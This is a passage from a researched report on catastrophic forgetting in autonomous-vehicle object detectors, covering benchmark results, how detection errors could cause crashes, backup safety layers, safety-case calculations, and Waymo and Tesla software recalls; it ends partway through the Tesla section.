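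Camera detectors do no better. In *Severity of Catastrophic Forgetting in Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Witte, Schuster and colleagues (2023) trained Faster R-CNN on nine classes from BDD100K, a set of 100,000 street images from the United States, and then fine-tuned it on pedestrians. Mean AP on the original nine classes fell from 28.7 (49.7 for cars) to 0.0.

To test one possible cause of the forgetting, they also used the hidden labels during the update to find the old objects in the new images, and ignored the loss wherever the detector would have been penalized for detecting one. Training no longer treated those correct detections as mistakes, but the detector forgot just as much.

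This result weakens the case that missing annotations are the main cause of forgetting. Pseudo-labels may help mostly because they also add positive examples of the old classes, which this test did not include. However, the experiment covers one type of detector, and every other region in the images could still push down the old classes' scores.

### Pseudo-labels on LiDAR scans

Khan and colleagues' method, *CL3DOD*, combines pseudo-labels and distillation with a copy of the new detector whose weights are a running average of the detector's weights during training. An extra loss penalizes the detector when its predictions differ from the copy's. The researchers test the averaged copy.

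Khan and colleagues adjusted distillation for LiDAR by giving both models the same sampled points. Uni3DETR starts some of its prediction slots from points sampled from the scan. If the two models sampled separately, they could choose different points, and the same slot could then refer to a parked car in one model and a tree in the other.

On nuScenes, average forgetting after two updates was 2.27 points, compared with 52.38 for fine-tuning. Pedestrian AP fell only from 82.2 to 79.2. But the final mAP over all ten classes was 55.45, about seven points below joint training. The gaps were largest for the newest classes, with an AP of 36.3 instead of 51.5 for bicycles and 56.6 instead of 69.1 for motorcycles.

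The forgetting score also leaves out how much the old classes would have improved with full retraining. Cars scored 81.6 when the detector first learned them and 78.9 at the end, a loss of 2.7 points. A detector trained jointly on all ten classes scored 86.3 for cars, 7.4 points higher than the updated detector.

The results on KITTI were worse, even after a single update:

| Class (KITTI, Easy) | Before the update | Fine-tuning | *CL3DOD* | Old detector frozen | Joint training |
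|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 82.62 | 0.17 | 68.45 | 87.06 | 80.96 |
| Pedestrian | 66.48 | 0.00 | 53.57 | 66.12 | 63.58 |
| Cyclist | 88.03 | 0.00 | 76.61 | 87.77 | 85.03 |
| Van | none | 50.4 | 53.69 | 23.98 | 54.00 |
| Truck | none | 2.98 | 2.54 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The detector's score fell by almost 13 points on pedestrians and 14 on cars, although it learned vans nearly as well as a jointly trained detector did. KITTI's training scans contain only 488 trucks, too few for any of the methods to learn. Khan and colleagues found that the protected detector often missed distant objects and those with few laser points. They didn't test why KITTI was so much harder than nuScenes, but its smaller size and the similarity between vans and cars may have contributed.

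To see which parts of the method mattered, they removed them in turn and measured the mAP after the first update.

| Protection | nuScenes, old classes | nuScenes, new classes | KITTI, old classes | KITTI, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning) | 8.18 | 58.48 | 0.06 | 26.68 |
| Pseudo-labels | 46.24 | 68.96 | 62.94 | 24.58 |
| Pseudo-labels and distillation | 46.12 | 68.57 | 61.40 | 30.47 |
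| Pseudo-labels and averaged model | 45.33 | 68.93 | 67.36 | 25.35 |
| All three | 45.88 | 68.79 | 66.21 | 28.11 |

Pseudo-labels prevented most of the forgetting. On nuScenes they preserved almost all of the original 46.28 by themselves, and adding the other two parts made the result slightly worse. Distillation helped only on KITTI, where it improved detection of the new classes but not of the old ones it was supposed to protect. Khan and colleagues suspect that distillation sometimes hinders the detector because it also applies to slots that contain background or new objects.

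The confidence threshold for pseudo-labels had a larger effect than distillation. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.65 on KITTI increased mAP on the old classes from 66.21 to 70.53 but reduced mAP on the new classes from 28.11 to 19.84. The choice of threshold can therefore make the same method look better at remembering old classes or at learning new ones.

Earlier methods forgot more. Khan and colleagues cite an average forgetting of 18.93 for *SDCoT++* (2024) on the same KITTI classes, compared with 12.83 for *CL3DOD*. *CL2OD* (2025) lost 10.20 points on nuScenes after one update and 9.70 after two. Neither comparison is controlled, because the methods use different detectors, and *CL2OD* also splits the data differently.

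### Freezing the old detector

Khan and colleagues also tried freezing all the old weights and training only a new output layer. On KITTI, this preserved accuracy on the old classes, but vans scored less than half of what they did with joint training. After the first nuScenes update, the old classes' score was again almost unchanged at 46.09. Trucks reached an AP of 38.3, presumably because they resemble trailers, but pedestrians reached only 0.8. Features learned from cars, trailers and construction vehicles evidently helped little in detecting people.

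In the second nuScenes update, the first three classes fell from 46.09 to 15.49 and the next three from 22.01 to zero, even though the old weights were still frozen. The four new classes reached only 1.43. Khan and colleagues attribute the poor learning to the method's limited ability to adapt, but that doesn't explain why the old classes got worse.

There are at least two possible causes. The running averages that some layers use to rescale their inputs can keep changing after a developer freezes the weights. Or the badly trained new output layer may have produced so many confident false alarms that they displaced the correct boxes, since a detector returns only a limited number. Car AP on KITTI also rose by more than four points under freezing, which suggests that the frozen detector's behaviour changed there too. Developers who freeze the weights therefore still have reason to test the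 old classes.

### From the city to the highway, night and rain

An update may also keep the same classes and add footage from new conditions. *CLAD* (Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for this case, built from SODA10M, a set of dashcam images from Chinese cities. The benchmark has six classes (pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram or bus, and tricycle) and four stages: clear days in the city, daytime highways, night, and rainy days. Labels for all six classes are available at every stage.

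In their work on distillation, Verwimp and colleagues fine-tuned Faster R-CNN through the four stages and measured the mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Trained through | City | Highway | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 64.2 | | | |
| Highway | 53.5 | 54.3 | | |
| Night | 51.2 | 44.2 | 74.7 | |
| Rain | 53.0 | 50.1 | 61.5 | 74.4 |

Average forgetting was 9.5 points, which is serious but far less than the complete losses in the class-incremental tests. The score on city streets fell by more than ten points in the highway stage. The 1,329 highway images contain only 30 pedestrians and 11 cyclists, compared with 4,397 and 5,885 in the city images, so the move to highways also nearly removed two classes from training. The highway score later recovered six points in the rain stage, probably because the rain images were also taken in daylight.

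Distillation reduced forgetting but produced a worse final detector than fine-tuning did. *Faster ILOD* lost only 3.6 points on average, but it learned the night and rain images poorly, so its mean score over the four conditions was 55.6, compared with 59.8 for fine-tuning. The improved distillation method of Verwimp and colleagues reached 59.3. A method with replay reached 60.1, only 0.3 points above fine-tuning.

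In 2021, 55 teams entered a public competition that used the same four stages and limited storage to 250 images. In *2nd Place Solution for SODA10M Challenge 2021*, Acharya and Kanan (2021) filled their buffer with the images that showed the most pedestrians, cyclists and tricycles.

| Version of the detector | Mean mAP over four conditions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 55.40 |
| Replay | 56.05 |
| Replay, full-size images | 59.93 |
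| Replay, full-size images, tuned learning rate | 62.35 |
| The same, with less confident scores | 63.30 |
| Joint training, none of these changes | 65.60 |

Replay alone added less than a point, while ordinary training improvements added seven. Those improvements would presumably have helped joint training too, so the real gap is probably larger than the 2.3 points in the table.

According to Verwimp and colleagues, the winning team gained even more by replacing a convolutional backbone with a transformer called Swin. This raised the score by over 15 points and cut forgetting from 14.3 to 1.7. The third-placed team finished at 59.0, slightly below fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting.

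Witte and colleagues found a smaller benefit from the same kind of backbone. When Faster R-CNN was trained on SODA10M's daytime images and then its night images, relative forgetting was 19.6% with a convolutional backbone and 14.8% with Swin. For two other types of detector, relative forgetting was over 25%. A better backbone therefore seems to help, but the winning team's result is unusually good and also depended on replay and distillation.

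Witte and colleagues also showed that training order affects forgetting. On BDD100K, training on day, then night, then dawn and dusk images gave relative forgetting of 15.0%. In the reverse order, which ends with day, later training improved performance on the earlier conditions by 11.5%. Daytime images are the most common, and finishing with a large and varied set can help with every condition.

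### Fifteen kinds of street image

The 15 settings in the first *RICO* benchmark differ much more, ranging from ordinary streets to drone footage and computer-generated scenes. Neuwirth-Trapp and colleagues kept the backbone frozen and trained the rest of the detector on 2,782 images per stage.

| Method | Final mAP, 15 settings | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30.6 | 19.4 |
| Pseudo-labels and distillation | 30.7 | 19.1 |
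| *Augmented Box Replay* | 32.8 | 15.3 |
| Replay of 1% of earlier images | 40.2 | 8.9 |
| Replay of 10% | 43.1 | 4.4 |
| Separate small additions for each setting | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Joint training | 43.8 | none |
| A separate detector for each setting | 49.4 | none |

Storing and replaying 1% of the images from each earlier setting, about 28 chosen at random, added almost ten points. Foreground shift is hardly a problem here, since the classes stay the same and the stored labels don't go out of date.

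Pseudo-labels, which had worked well on nuScenes, made almost no difference, probably because few labels are missing in this benchmark. Distillation had a different weakness. Before training on a new setting, the fine-tuned detector averaged only 27.5 on it, compared with nearly 50 for a detector trained on that setting alone. Its predictions were therefore poor training targets for the next detector. A manufacturer could have the same problem if it used its current model to label footage from a new camera.

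The separate additions are small adjustments to the backbone and an output layer for each setting. The program chooses a set by comparing the image with earlier ones. This method hardly forgets, but it scored about six points lower on new settings than separate detectors did. In the second *RICO* benchmark, where each stage also adds a class, it ended at 28.9, compared with 37.5 for fine-tuning. *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection* (2026) also freezes everything except small added parts after the first setting, so it could have the same limit.

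Reversing the order of the 15 settings raised the final score of fine-tuning from 30.6 to 38.3. With 10% replay, the final score was between 42 and 43.5 for all five orders. A manufacturer can't choose the order in which new cities, cameras and weather arrive, so this consistency is a practical advantage of replay.

### Where the tests exaggerate forgetting

Withholding the old labels probably exaggerates forgetting more than any other feature of these tests. A manufacturer that pays people to label e-scooters in new footage can also have them label the cars and pedestrians. In the second *RICO* benchmark, which simulates this case, fine-tuning scored only one point below joint training. The frozen backbone may also have limited forgetting.

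The strict version remains realistic in some cases. A developer might add a class from a purchased dataset with labels for only that class, or a supplier might update a detector without access to the customer's labels.

Dividing the classes into separate groups is also artificial. For *CLAD*, Verwimp and colleagues reviewed 60 papers on continual learning from three major conferences in 2021. In 90% of the image-classification experiments, each class appeared in only one stage. On the road, the mix of classes changes gradually, and common classes such as cars keep reappearing. Even for the *CLAD* detector that trained on almost no highway pedestrians, the night stage included 628 more pedestrians.

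Small datasets probably exaggerate forgetting as well. Witte and colleagues suspect that a detector is less likely to overfit to one condition on BDD100K than on SODA10M, which has about a tenth as many labelled images. A manufacturer with millions of images would face even less risk of overfitting, although an update aimed at one rare class could use as few images as the updates in the tests.

### Where the tests understate it

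The driving experiments that add classes include very few updates. *CL3DOD* went through two updates on nuScenes and one on KITTI, and its average forgetting on nuScenes rose from 0.40 after the first to 2.27 after the second. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, but longer sequences of updates degraded pseudo-labels in the indoor experiments of *Breaking the Model Forgetting Cycle in Long-Incremental 3D Object Detection*. A vehicle in service for ten years could go through many more updates than these experiments tested, if each new model starts from the last one.

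Khan and colleagues also allowed the same scans to appear in every stage. The old detector could therefore pseudo-label scans it had trained on with correct labels, which makes the pseudo-labels more accurate than they would be on new footage. They did this so that changes in the scenes wouldn't be confused with the effect of new classes, but it favours their method. When *YOLO-IOD* removed the shared images from a COCO test, every method lost between 0.6 and 2.0 points of AP. The loss could be greater for a manufacturer whose new footage comes from another country or sensor.

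nuScenes is unusually well suited to pseudo-labels because its scans contain 34 labelled objects on average, many of them from the old classes. But the highway stage of *CLAD* has only one pedestrian for every 44 images. If a developer updated a detector on footage like that, even perfect pseudo-labels would provide only 30 pedestrian examples.

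## What would a forgotten class do to a vehicle?

The experiments described so far measured losses in detection scores, and none put an updated detector into a vehicle, so any link from forgetting to collisions is an inference. The evidence for it comes from simulations in which researchers deliberately added detection errors, and from a well-documented crash that was not caused by forgetting.

### From a missed box to late braking

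In a conventional self-driving system, detection is the first of several steps. A tracker links the detector's boxes across frames, so that a pedestrian becomes a single object with a position and a speed. A prediction step estimates where each object will go. The planner then chooses a path and a speed that avoid those places, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

The tracker can bridge short gaps in detection. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that takes ten LiDAR scans per second and drops an object only after nine missed scans in a row. But a tracker can't keep tracking an object that the detector never found. If the detector misses a pedestrian from the start, the planner has no pedestrian on its list and treats that piece of road as free.

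At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so it travels about 7 metres further for each half second that braking is delayed. Firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 14 metres. Suppose a pedestrian is just far enough away for the car to stop in time. If braking starts half a second late, the car hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. If it starts a second late, the car doesn't slow down before the impact.

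### Background, wrong class or too late

An updated detector could treat a pedestrian as background, find the pedestrian but assign the wrong class, or find the pedestrian late.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car crossing a one-way street on which five other vehicles had the right of way. Simple control software looked for a long enough gap. Without added errors, roughly one run in a hundred ended in a collision. Removing an approaching vehicle from the information sent to the control software multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, more than any other type of error they tried. The effect depended heavily on the situation. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle multiplied the odds by about six, while doing the same with the third lowered them.

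A wrong class may be harmless. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that a car that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, but still brakes, has avoided the collision. But the class can determine how the software expects an object to move.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar first detected her about six seconds before the impact, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. For the next five seconds, the software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that every change of class made the software ignore her earlier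 positions when predicting her path. The software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary.

WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported that the software identified the pedestrian as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely. By design, the software also delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency.

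This crash is relevant because forgetful detectors also tend to locate objects from old classes correctly but misclassify them. A planner that relies on class names could then predict the wrong movement for an object the detector has located. Nobody has attributed the crash itself to forgetting, and the NTSB's findings point to the design of the software.

Late detection is harder to infer from published scores, because AP doesn't record when a detector first finds an object. Forgetting could plausibly lower the confidence scores for pedestrians, so that the scores pass the detection threshold only when the pedestrians are close and large in the image. Khan and colleagues found that their updated LiDAR detector often missed distant objects. In the simulated crossing, delaying all perception by 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on the odds of a collision, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled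 them. The delay needed to raise the odds would differ at other speeds and traffic gaps.

### Five misses in a row

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them in the next. If misses were independent, a detector with a 5% miss rate would miss the same pedestrian in five successive frames with a probability of 0.05⁵, or 0.0000003. With a 50% miss rate, the probability would be 0.03, so even a severely damaged detector running at ten frames per second would find most pedestrians within half a second.

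Misses caused by forgetting are unlikely to be independent from frame to frame, because the weights stay the same and the image changes little in a tenth of a second. If the updated detector no longer recognizes a person in a wheelchair, it will probably miss that person frame after frame. A miss rate of 5% could mean that the detector misses every pedestrian in one frame out of twenty, or one pedestrian out of twenty in every frame. A score computed frame by frame is the same in both cases, but the tracker can repair only the scattered misses, not the repeated ones.

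Nascimento and colleagues compared intermittent errors with permanent ones, giving each error a probability between 1% and 50%. In the intermittent runs, the program drew a new random number in each cycle of about 15 milliseconds, so errors came and went. In the permanent runs, it drew once, and any error lasted for the whole run. Across all types of error, the intermittent version raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 2.3 and the permanent version by a factor of 3.9, although on average fewer than one in five of the permanent runs contained an error.

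Piazzoni and colleagues found something similar when they tested Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. When the car followed another vehicle, the length of detection gaps affected safety much more than the share of frames with a detection. Once the detector found the vehicle in about 75% of frames, finding it more often brought no further benefit.

Short gaps in detection were more dangerous with a jaywalker. Each time the software lost track of the pedestrian, it treated the next detection as a new object with no known speed. When the probability of losing the track was near 50% per frame, the software couldn't predict that the vehicle and the pedestrian would cross paths, so it didn't brake. An unstable detector can therefore cause a collision even if it never misses a pedestrian for long.

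### How the average can rise

An update can make a detector much worse at finding pedestrians and still raise its mean AP across classes (mAP). Suppose a detector has ten classes, and an update lowers pedestrian AP from 70 to 40 but raises AP for each of the other nine classes from 60 to 64. The total rises by 6 points (−30 + 9 × 4), so the mAP rises from 61.0 to 61.6. A developer who looked only at the mAP would count this update as an improvement.

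The 30-point drop is hypothetical but not extreme, since unprotected fine-tuning reduced pedestrian AP on KITTI to zero.

The AP for pedestrians can also overstate or understate the danger. It gives a person 60 metres away on the pavement the same weight as a person in front of the bumper. A drop could therefore come mostly from harmless misses, while a small loss in detecting children or wheelchair users might barely lower the AP.

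### Why an update is different from an ordinary error

Even a detector that has never been updated makes mistakes, but an update can introduce the same mistake in every vehicle that receives it. At the time of the Tempe crash, the rest of Uber's Volvo test fleet was running the same system. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, expect pressure to keep fleets fairly uniform, although differences in hardware will still produce many variants.

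A dangerous situation that a single car would meet once in ten years would occur about 27 times a day across a fleet of 100,000 cars. A fleet-wide update can also spread a repair quickly. Uber said its revised software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

Forgetting also changes behavior that people have learned to rely on. Engineers may have chosen speeds and braking thresholds to suit the deployed model. A driver who has watched the car brake for pedestrians for two years has little reason to expect it to stop doing so after an overnight update. Marko and colleagues warn that fixing an error or adding a function can have side effects on functions already proven, and conclude that an updated vehicle may need a form of recertification. They are discussing software in general, but a forgotten class would be such a side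 effect.

### Which backups would fail too?

A car rarely depends on one detector, which is the best reason to doubt that forgetting would lead to collisions. How much a backup helps depends on whether it uses the updated network.

Having several sensors protects a vehicle less than one might expect. The Uber car had radar, LiDAR and cameras, but its software combined data from all three to choose a single class for each object. A fault in such a shared step affects the result whichever sensor detected the object. As *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains, running identical copies of a detector does not help either, because they share the same faults. Separate networks for cameras and LiDAR would be safer if the developer updated only one of them. If the developer trained both on new data in which pedestrians were unlabelled, both could forget pedestrians.

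A stronger backup looks for obstacles without naming them. To avoid hitting something, a car needs to know where it is but not what it is. Bansal and colleagues use a geometric algorithm that separates LiDAR points on the ground from those on obstacles and groups the obstacle points. It has no trained weights, so an update to the neural network can't make it forget anything. Under stated conditions, it will detect any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

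y ≥ a × x + b,

where a and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.01 for a and 0.2 metres for b, it would detect a child one metre tall at any distance up to 80 metres. The braking distance then determines how fast the car can safely drive. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the car could hit, this safety layer overrides it and stops the car.

This would probably work for a forgotten pedestrian standing in the road. It is less suited to a pedestrian about to step off the pavement, because the car may need to predict the movement before anything is in its path. Stopping for everything nearby would solve that problem but make the car almost unusable. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses emergency braking as an example. The car may have to stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly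 for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal can't distinguish the two.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer designed to be less disruptive. The layer first requests a new plan from the main system to avoid the obstacle, and stops the car only if that plan is also unsafe. It can also use the lanes detected by the main system's neural network, because lane detection doesn't depend on obstacle detection and a fault in one need not spread to the other. This independence would need to be checked again if a single network with a shared backbone did both jobs, since one update could then damage both.

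*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests another last-resort brake in simulation. It missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead, all of them at low speed. However, the simulation assumed that the system already had a stable track of that vehicle. In another set of runs, the system braked in 1.1% of the cases where no braking was required.

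Maps don't share the detector's weights, but they contain little information about pedestrians. Uber's map contained road markings, kerbs, traffic signals and buildings, but no moving objects.

Runtime monitors, which check the main system while the car is driving, vary in how independent they are of that system. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish monitors built into the model from external ones, but even an external monitor may read the model's internal features or outputs. They also warn that a neural network can be wrong with high confidence, so its own scores are a poor way to detect its errors.

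*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to predict collisions from a driving model's internal outputs. When its alarms triggered braking in simulated emergencies, the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. On recorded driving data, 11% to 21% of the predicted collisions involved an object that the driving model had not detected. At the same false-alarm rate, a simpler version of the monitor caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others. In one simulation, the driving model missed a bus directly ahead and the simpler monitor gave no warning.

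Xiong and colleagues trained each monitor for one driving model with fixed weights. Updating the model would change the internal outputs that the monitor uses as input, so the monitor could become unreliable at the same time as the detector. Xiong and colleagues didn't test the effect of updates, but a developer would have to retrain or at least retest the monitor with each one.

The human driver is fully independent of the network but is often not watching. The safety driver in Tempe was looking at a video on a mobile device. The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, separate from Uber's software, but it was designed to switch off during the tests.

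### From error rates to crashes

Engineers need a way to decide how many misses are too many. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Salay and colleagues developed a template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), for the part of this argument that connects a detector's errors to crashes.

It begins with a dangerous situation, such as a stopped car ahead, and a pattern of errors that could cause a crash in that situation. The probability of such a crash is then at most

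P(situation) × P(error pattern, given the situation) × P(crash, given both).

One example uses a LiDAR detector that scans ten times per second in a car with a top speed of 40 km/h. In the worst case, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five scans, makes a collision with a stopped car unavoidable. The tracker bridges the first nine misses, so the detector must miss the stopped car in at least 14 scans to cause that interruption. The approach lasts at most 55 scans.

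In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of test scans. Salay and colleagues added a margin for sampling error, which raised this to 6.7%. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 scans is

Σ C(55, n) × 0.067ⁿ × 0.933⁵⁵⁻ⁿ, summed over n = 14 to 55,

where C(55, n) is the number of ways to choose n scans out of 55. The result is 0.0000115. In crowded scenes the measured miss rate was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but there were only 67 test scans. The margin raised it to 11%, giving a probability of 0.00206. Crowded scenes therefore account for almost 90% of the combined figure of 0.0001, even though they are rare.

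Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection, an intersection every 500 metres, and a crash whenever the error pattern occurs. Under these assumptions, their limit works out to one crash in about 5,000 km. This is a deliberately pessimistic upper bound, not a forecast that vehicles would crash this often.

The bound is very sensitive to the miss rate. If an update tripled the rate in ordinary scenes from 6.7% to 20%, the same formula would give a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.0000115. The combined bound for ordinary and crowded scenes would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.19, a factor of nearly 2,000.

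Salay and colleagues argue that retraining directly affects only the claims about misses in single scans. A developer can rerun those tests and recalculate the rest. This is a real advantage for a detector that changes often, but forgetting could undermine other claims too:

| Claim | Value in the example | Recheck after retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| How often the car meets the situation | Once per 500 metres | Usually not |
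| Misses in single scans | 5.2% and 4.5% | Yes, according to Salay and colleagues |
| Formula for 14 or more misses | Assumes independence | Yes, if misses now repeat |
| The pattern covers every dangerous error | Considers missed cars only | Yes, if new kinds of error appear |
| Chance of a crash, given the pattern | 1 | No, already the worst case |

The most worrying assumption is independence. Suppose an update makes the detector miss one unusual type of car in every scan, and one stopped car in 1,000 is of that type. The miss rate per scan rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 1,479 ordinary test scans, so the formula's result hardly changes. But the actual probability of 14 misses rises by about 0.001 per encounter, ten times the bound of 0.0001. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence fails for unusual cars and propose a separate formula for them,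 but the developer would have to know which cars the updated detector had forgotten before applying it.

If the bound is too high, a developer can sometimes restrict the conditions in which the vehicle may drive. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies ISCaP to the same situation and excludes two of ten sets of operating conditions. Such a restriction could work for a detector that fails in heavy rain, but not for one that has forgotten pedestrians, at least not in a city.

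## How are vehicles updated in practice, and what do the rules require?

Restricting where a vehicle may drive can also be a quick repair, and it can't cause forgetting because it doesn't change the vehicle's neural networks. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected the water and slowed down but did not stop. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its fleet away from higher-speed roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent repair when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

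Most repairs change the software. Some of the most detailed public evidence of how that can go wrong comes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, when they find a safety defect. A recall in this sense is a formal notice and a free repair. The cars don't necessarily have to go to a workshop, because the repair can be an over-the-air update, which is software that the maker sends to vehicles by wireless network.

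### From the data centre to the fleet

The maker trains the perception model on its own computers, then sends the finished weights to many vehicles in a software release. Cars do not normally learn while they drive. The recall reports are consistent with this, because Waymo and Tesla both used release records to identify the vehicles affected by a faulty update. Those records would have been of little use if every car had kept learning by itself.

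Waymo releases new software on a regular schedule and updates its fleet in stages. An urgent repair took 12 days to reach all affected vehicles in November 2025, and another took 13 days in June 2026. Staging limits the damage only if a fault shows up before the last vehicles have the new release. Suppose a robotaxi encounters a tractor once every 500 days on average, and 100 cars run a new release for a week. They would encounter one or two tractors, too few to distinguish a forgotten class from an ordinary missed detection.

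A maker can also roll back an update by returning vehicles to an earlier release. This is the most direct remedy for forgetting, because the old weights still contain whatever the new ones have lost. Tesla rolled back an update in 2021, but only after it discovered a problem.

The recall reports give releases, dates, vehicle numbers and the decisions of safety committees, but very little information about testing. Waymo described the validation of its November repair only as "successful", and Tesla wrote that its engineers could no longer reproduce the fault. Neither company described any tests of whether the cars could still do what they had done correctly before the repair. They also didn't state whether they had retrained a neural network, what data they used or whether they started from the deployed model's weights.

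These reports therefore do not show whether any maker trains its detector on new classes without the old data. They are legal notices about defects, so companies have no reason to explain their training methods in them, though they may do so elsewhere.

### The release that changed how cars treated school buses

An update regression is something the deployed model did correctly and the updated model does wrongly, whatever the cause. Waymo described one in unusual detail in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. After an update in late summer 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on.

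The fault came from two parts of the software that had previously worked together without this problem. One part had features that kept the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. If the software classified the car as blocking one, the car would move on. The other part predicted what other road users intended to do, and the new release changed how it made those predictions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, so the car drove on.

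| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the new driverless release |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment across the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes a bus with its stop arm out |
| 25 September | First of 12 related traffic citations |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
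| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides on an urgent repair outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The repair goes out in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The release affected all 3,067 vehicles in the driverless fleet that had received it. Waymo reported no collisions.

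The first known case of a Waymo car passing a school bus came after broad deployment, so the staged release did not catch the problem. Waymo's field monitoring picked up that case, but the company only later recognized it as the first of a series, because a single case could have been an ordinary mistake. Waymo's engineers found the cause by analyzing why such cases had become more frequent, which required knowing how often they had happened before.

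According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), media reports prompted the October investigation.

This was a change to prediction, not forgetting in a detector. The cars slowed or stopped for the buses before driving on, and Waymo said the sensors for detecting and avoiding road users remained fully functional. Its account gives no indication that training on a new class had made the system worse at detecting an old one.

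The case is still relevant because it shows that a regression can pass a large operator's validation and reach its whole fleet. It also shows that an unchanged component can start to cause harm. The features for priority vehicles had not changed, but they depended on predictions that the update had altered. A braking rule tuned to the deployed detector's confidence scores could fail in the same way if an update changed those scores.

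Waymo's repair changed the software's priorities so that it no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. Waymo also mentioned other improvements to behaviour around school buses, but did not describe going back to the old prediction method.

### After the repair

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district in Texas told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced software updates to solve the problem. The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day until the company could be sure they would obey the law.

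The Austin district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Together, these figures exceed Waymo's 12 because they count all documented violations, whereas Waymo counted only the citations it had linked to this fault.

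The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further cases from January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the 12 January case. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

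A second Austin case, on 14 January, involved a bus on a route for students with special needs. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause for any of these cases when it published its account in March.

The August release doesn't obviously explain the 12 January case, since the car stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it the wrong answer. Forgetting doesn't explain it well either, because the software would hardly have requested help unless it had detected a possible school bus. Its confidence about the signals was evidently too low for an automatic decision, and the NTSB's account doesn't explain why.

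In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a repair worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished the repair, but that period was also much longer. About two months passed between the broad deployment of the August release and the end of the repair, and almost a year between the repair and the query. The timing therefore doesn't prove that the repair failed, since most incidents could fall in the later period even if each car passed fewer buses per school day than before.

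Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query, which is not a finding, will also examine what caused the incidents after the software fix. Those incidents might share the first ones' cause or have several others, including errors by remote assistants.

### Tesla's withdrawn release

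Tesla's October 2021 case is more closely related to perception. On the evening of 23 October, the company sent release 2021.36.5.2 to a limited group of customers with early access to its driver-assistance software. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking for no reason.

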